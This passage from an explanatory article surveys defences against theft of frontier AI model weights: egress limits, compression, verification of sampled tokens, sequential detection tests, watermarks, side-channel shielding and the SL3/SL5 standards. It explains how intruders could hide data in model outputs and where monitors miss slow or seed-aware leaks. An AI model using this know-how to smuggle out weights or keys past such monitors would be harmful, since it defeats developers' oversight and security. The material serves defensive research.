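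Restricting what the model returns is a separate measure, aimed at customers who try to calculate weights from its answers. OpenAI and Google, for example, have limited logit bias. Such limits don't affect an intruder already on the server.

Thiergart and colleagues don't solve the problem of public inference at SL5, because their network contains no publicly accessible systems. A company could use a model for its own research inside that network, but it would have to serve customers from a copy elsewhere, with weaker protection. They wrote the draft mainly for a company close to automating AI research, which they expect would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

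### What an egress limit can and can't do

Both stages can use an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave the network that holds the weights. The calculation is simple:

transfer time = size of the copy in bits / permitted bits per second

A 2 TB copy has 16 trillion bits. The table gives the time a thief would need if they could use the whole allowance.

| Limit | 2 TB copy (16-bit weights) | 0.5 TB copy (4-bit weights) | Data that can leave per day |
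|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 10.8 TB |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 108 GB |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 GB |

A training cluster can work with a low limit because it mainly needs to send out test results and logs. Even the lowest limit in the table allows more than a gigabyte of text a day. A public service handling 500 billion tokens a day needs far more, an average of 185 megabits per second and higher rates at busy times. A thief who took over that whole allowance would have the 16-bit copy in a day, or in 100 days using 1 percent of it.

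The allowance has to be much larger if the service also produces speech or video. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues estimate that half an hour of speech per customer per day takes up 960 times as much data as ten pages of text, and half an hour of video 37,500 times as much. They suggest keeping the language model on separate machines that send only text to the systems that produce speech or video. The operator can then set a low limit on the connection between the language model and those systems.

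An intruder with administrator rights could change a limit set in software on the same machine. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit at the edge of the enclave. They also suggest reducing the data that has to leave the enclave, for example by removing the model's reasoning from its answers or sending out only summarised results. None of this stops someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so the limit has to be combined with control over who enters.

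Compression weakens an egress limit because a smaller copy takes less time to transfer. At 10 megabits per second, the 2 TB original would take 18.5 days, but a copy 16 times smaller would take 28 hours. Brown and colleagues argue that a thief can accept a much rougher copy than an operator would, because the thief can repair it with further training.

The paper's evidence comes from small models. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test after compression to 1.15 bits per weight and repair, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, though its repair used only 50 million tokens of training instead of 1 billion. The paper also suggests that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but this is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the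 originals, not on tests of whether the model still works well. A developer choosing a limit should still allow for a copy much smaller than the model it serves.

A limit mainly gives the defender time to notice the theft. If the chance of detection is p per day and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with this probability:

probability of success = (1 − p)^T

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. At that rate, even a theft lasting 185 days would succeed 83 percent of the time. If better monitoring raised the daily chance to 1 percent, it would succeed 16 percent of the time. The formula uses the same chance for every day, although a thief who moves more data is probably easier to notice.

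### Checking the answers on a trusted machine

Monitoring a public service is difficult because an intruder could hide data in the model's answers. A model normally chooses at random among several plausible tokens, but a compromised server could choose tokens that encode the data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes repeating the choices on a trusted machine to check them.

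This is possible because the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. In one common method, the server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "cat" has a score of 2.0 and "dog" has 1.8, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so a server that follows the method must return "dog", and if the log shows "cat", something went wrong.

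An honest server sometimes returns a different token too, because GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal totals, this can change which one is chosen. The verifier therefore estimates how likely an honest server would be to return each token and accepts those that are likely enough.

The number of acceptable tokens limits how much an intruder can hide. If the verifier accepts k tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. In the experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2 percent of positions.

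The researchers used 500 prompts from real conversations and four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that the check would reduce the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper bound on what can get past the verifier, and it doesn't assume a particular method of theft.

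Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it. The trusted machine already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, typically at 3 to 10 times the throughput of generation. It also only needs to check a random sample of answers, as long as the intruder can't predict which ones.

The scheme assumes that the logs and the verifier are trustworthy, that every output belongs to a recorded input, and that the intruder has no side channel. The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 10⁻² (1 percent) for honest tokens, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent). A service that checked all of its 500 billion tokens a day would have up to 5 billion false alarms a day at the first rate and about 50 million at the second.

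The 2025 paper left each company to decide how to combine warnings from many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises the alarm at the first token the earlier method rates as dangerous. The rule raised false alarms in 98 to 100 percent of test sequences of 250 answers from honest servers, and it missed every sequence from an attacker who didn't know the seed.

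Honest mismatches are common enough to explain the false alarms. They affected only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens in the four models tested, but 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore look for mismatches in which the totals were far apart, which rounding rarely causes. They first measure how often such events occur in honest answers, then update a running score after every new one:

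new score = old score × (1 + λ · (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. q is a cautious upper estimate of how often an honest server produces such a mismatch, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. If q is 0.1 and λ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and an ordinary one multiplies it by 0.8. For an honest server with a mismatch rate of 0.1, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If a compromised server causes more mismatches, the score tends to rise.

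The full method averages seven such scores and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. Another 0.5 percent allows for the risk that the honest rate was underestimated. The guarantee holds only while the model, its software and the mix of prompts stay the same.

The new test detected every sequence from an attacker without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It did worse against an attacker who knew the seed, detecting all the faster leaks from Qwen3-32B but almost none from two models of another design. One of these was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model for which the earlier paper reported a 200-fold slowdown. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a leak that is too slow to detect can also be too slow to extract a large model quickly.

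For example, the test missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token from that model. At this rate and 500 billion tokens a day, a thief would need almost three years to move 2 TB, even if every answer carried part of the data. But a 256-bit key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. Output verification therefore protects the weights much better than it protects the keys to them, and operators should keep the keys off the inference server if they can. Keeping the seeds off that server would also help, though the server needs random numbers from somewhere to choose its tokens.

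### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. The first makes the weights harder to compress. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights a little further while penalising similarities between the rows of its matrices, and the compressed copy grew by 3 to 10 percent. That would lengthen an 18.5-day transfer by two days at most.

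The second is a moving target, where the operator regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The paper shows that a thief can largely undo this. In a test on one layer, recovering usable weights took only tens of training steps, but restoring a whole model in one go was much harder.

The idea might work better against a probe, because correlation power analysis needs many traces of the same weight. Transforming the weights every hour would leave an attacker with far fewer usable traces of each value. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would protect only the matrices that the transformation changes.

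The third defence, a forensic watermark, helps investigators trace a theft but doesn't prevent it. The researchers hid a 128-bit message in one layer by slightly changing many of its weights. The message can record where and when a copy was stored. If a company gives every copy its own mark, investigators can tell which server a stolen model came from. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100, not counting the time to load the data.

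The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 percent of its bits were wrong, and error correction restored the complete message. This is a mild test, since the researchers used up to a billion tokens to repair their compressed models. They also didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove the watermark. Brown and colleagues consider watermarking the most attractive of the three because it requires few resources and is reasonably robust. But it helps only if investigators obtain the stolen weights, which may never happen if a state keeps them on its own machines.

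### Shielding, masking and shuffling

The most direct protection against a probe is to keep people with probes away from the chips. Thiergart and colleagues want all machines in the SL5 network to be kept in windowless, alarmed rooms modelled on those the US government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. Everyone would enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. Only staff with the highest internal clearance could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. The rooms would contain no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

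The draft also requires shielding against radio emissions, equipment that keeps signals from leaving over the power lines, and shielded racks for machines that process protected weights. These measures would make an attack like the one in *Kraken*, which worked from a metre away, much harder to carry out from outside. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions except for classified sites.

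Shielding a room doesn't protect against a technician who installs a probe inside a server. To guard against this, Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and can erase the secrets they store.

Engineers can also change the calculation so that the signals reveal less. One method, masking, splits each secret value into random parts. Suppose the weight is 3 and the chip calculates with numbers from 0 to 255, starting again at 0 after 255. It picks a random number, say 200, and stores the weight as 200 and 59, which add up to 3 because 259 − 256 = 3. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, it multiplies each part separately and gets 232 and 39. These add up to 271, which becomes 15, the correct product. Each run uses a new random number, so neither part alone has a fixed relation to the weight.

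Masking requires the chip to store two parts and do two multiplications for every weight. Steps such as ReLU take more work, because the sign of the result depends on both parts together. *MaskedNet* (2020), by Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, found that masking made a small network on an FPGA take 2.8 times as long to run and use 2.3 times as much of the chip. Encrypting memory in use slows inference far less. Language models also often use floating-point numbers, which are harder to mask well because they don't wrap around to zero. An attacker who combines the signals of both parts may still recover the weight, but usually needs many more traces.

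Shuffling randomizes the order of the calculations. If the chip can process a weight at any of 16 moments, an attacker who looks at one fixed moment sees the right weight in only a sixteenth of the traces. The correlation falls by a factor of 16, so the attack needs about 256 times as many traces. For an average 8-bit weight in *BarraCUDA*, that would raise the number from 300,000 to about 77 million. An attacker can offset part of this increase by combining measurements from several moments.

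Shuffling on a GPU would also make output verification less effective. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so outputs from honest servers would differ from the verifier's more often, and an intruder could hide more easily among those mismatches. Since nobody has recovered a large model through a physical side channel, operators of frontier models have little reason to accept these drawbacks yet. Masking may be worth the drawbacks for a small network in a device that customers take home.

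### The lists for SL3 and SL5

RAND and the SL5 Task Force have each turned a security level into a list of requirements. Both adapt a catalogue of security controls that many government suppliers already follow, Special Publication 800-53 from the US standards agency NIST.

| | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) | The draft by Thiergart and colleagues |
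| Attackers | Organised criminals and insiders | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |
| Content | 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors | Only measures that take years to prepare |
| Timetable | 6 to 12 months, in steps | Ready for use by 2028 or 2029 |

The SL3 list is meant for companies as they are now. SL5 would require new buildings and chips, so the task force wants companies to prepare before they decide whether they need it. A company that has prepared should be able to switch to SL5 within six months.

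Chip-level protection may take the longest to put in place. The SL5 draft requires AI chips that can protect weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. On Nvidia's Blackwell, some of this protection still depends on the CPU. New security features take years to develop, so companies have to negotiate them with chip makers while the next generations are still being designed.

### What companies promise and what the law requires

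In May 2025, Thiergart thought that the most advanced companies might have begun work on SL4, while some others were well below SL2. That month, Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and "preliminary" limits on outgoing traffic. These measures were aimed mainly at attackers without state backing, which is roughly the range of SL3. Anthropic didn't publish the traffic limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal the weights.

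Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's levels. Its 2025 versions recommend that the whole industry apply up to SL4 to models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI reported checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra. These statements include some of the measures on the two lists, but they can't be used to check each of RAND's 262 controls.

Companies have taken part in planning for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but note that those staff don't necessarily agree with the whole document. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is building mock data centres in coordination with frontier companies. These can show whether the design works in practice, but they don't protect any current model.

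The law requires much less detail. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification, but it doesn't set a security level. Under the act, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so companies don't have to report other thefts as critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, largely follows California's act.

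The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. It requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models, including released ones, and their physical infrastructure, though "adequate" is open to interpretation. Under a voluntary code of practice, companies should state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. This minimum again corresponds roughly to SL3. None of the three laws requires SL5.

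RAND has also studied how other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, enforce security standards. Enforcement depends on someone checking whether a company does what its documents describe. For weight security, the SL3 list gives an inspector something specific to check, which the wording of the laws does not.

### Is SL5 within reach?

Several people who want SL5 doubt that companies can reach it in time. Thiergart said in 2025 that the industry was probably about three years late, but that companies could certainly make attacks much more expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* notes that many people expect artificial general intelligence within one to three years. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so if that forecast is right, the most valuable models could arrive before the protection does. Nevo's *A Sprint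 Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner.

There is reason for optimism because governments already use many of these protections. Isolated networks, shielded rooms and two-person rules are decades old, and an egress limit requires no new research. But intelligence agencies also have legal powers to investigate their staff that companies lack, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting can be good enough against a state that spends years placing or recruiting an insider. They think companies may need classified contracts or new laws to get government help with vetting. Thiergart considers the existing US clearance process too slow for the industry, which also employs many people who aren't US citizens.

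Part of the disagreement comes from the word "plausibly" in the definition of SL5. No company can test itself against the secret methods of a foreign intelligence service, so two experts could disagree about whether the same data centre qualifies.

The slowdown in research is easier to see. Poolside's fast schedule relied on letting researchers freely copy and change earlier training runs. In a Weight Enclave, someone would have to test and sign each code change first. To limit this slowdown, the SL5 draft would let researchers experiment freely outside the enclaves with less sensitive models. This helps with ideas that researchers can test on a smaller model, but not with problems that appear only in the largest one.

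Training across several sites would suffer most. Each enclave has to fit into one facility, and enclaves can't connect to each other over a network. Anything above the egress limit has to travel on encrypted drives. At 0.1 megabits per second, even a compressed 20-gigabyte update of the trillion-weight model would take 18.5 days to send. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might work with one delivery of drives a day. If each training step takes ten seconds, the sites would complete 8,640 steps between deliveries, and nobody knows yet whether a frontier model would learn well that way. Thiergart and colleagues are asking for evidence that encrypted long-distance links could withstand a state's attacks, which would let them relax the rule against connecting enclaves.
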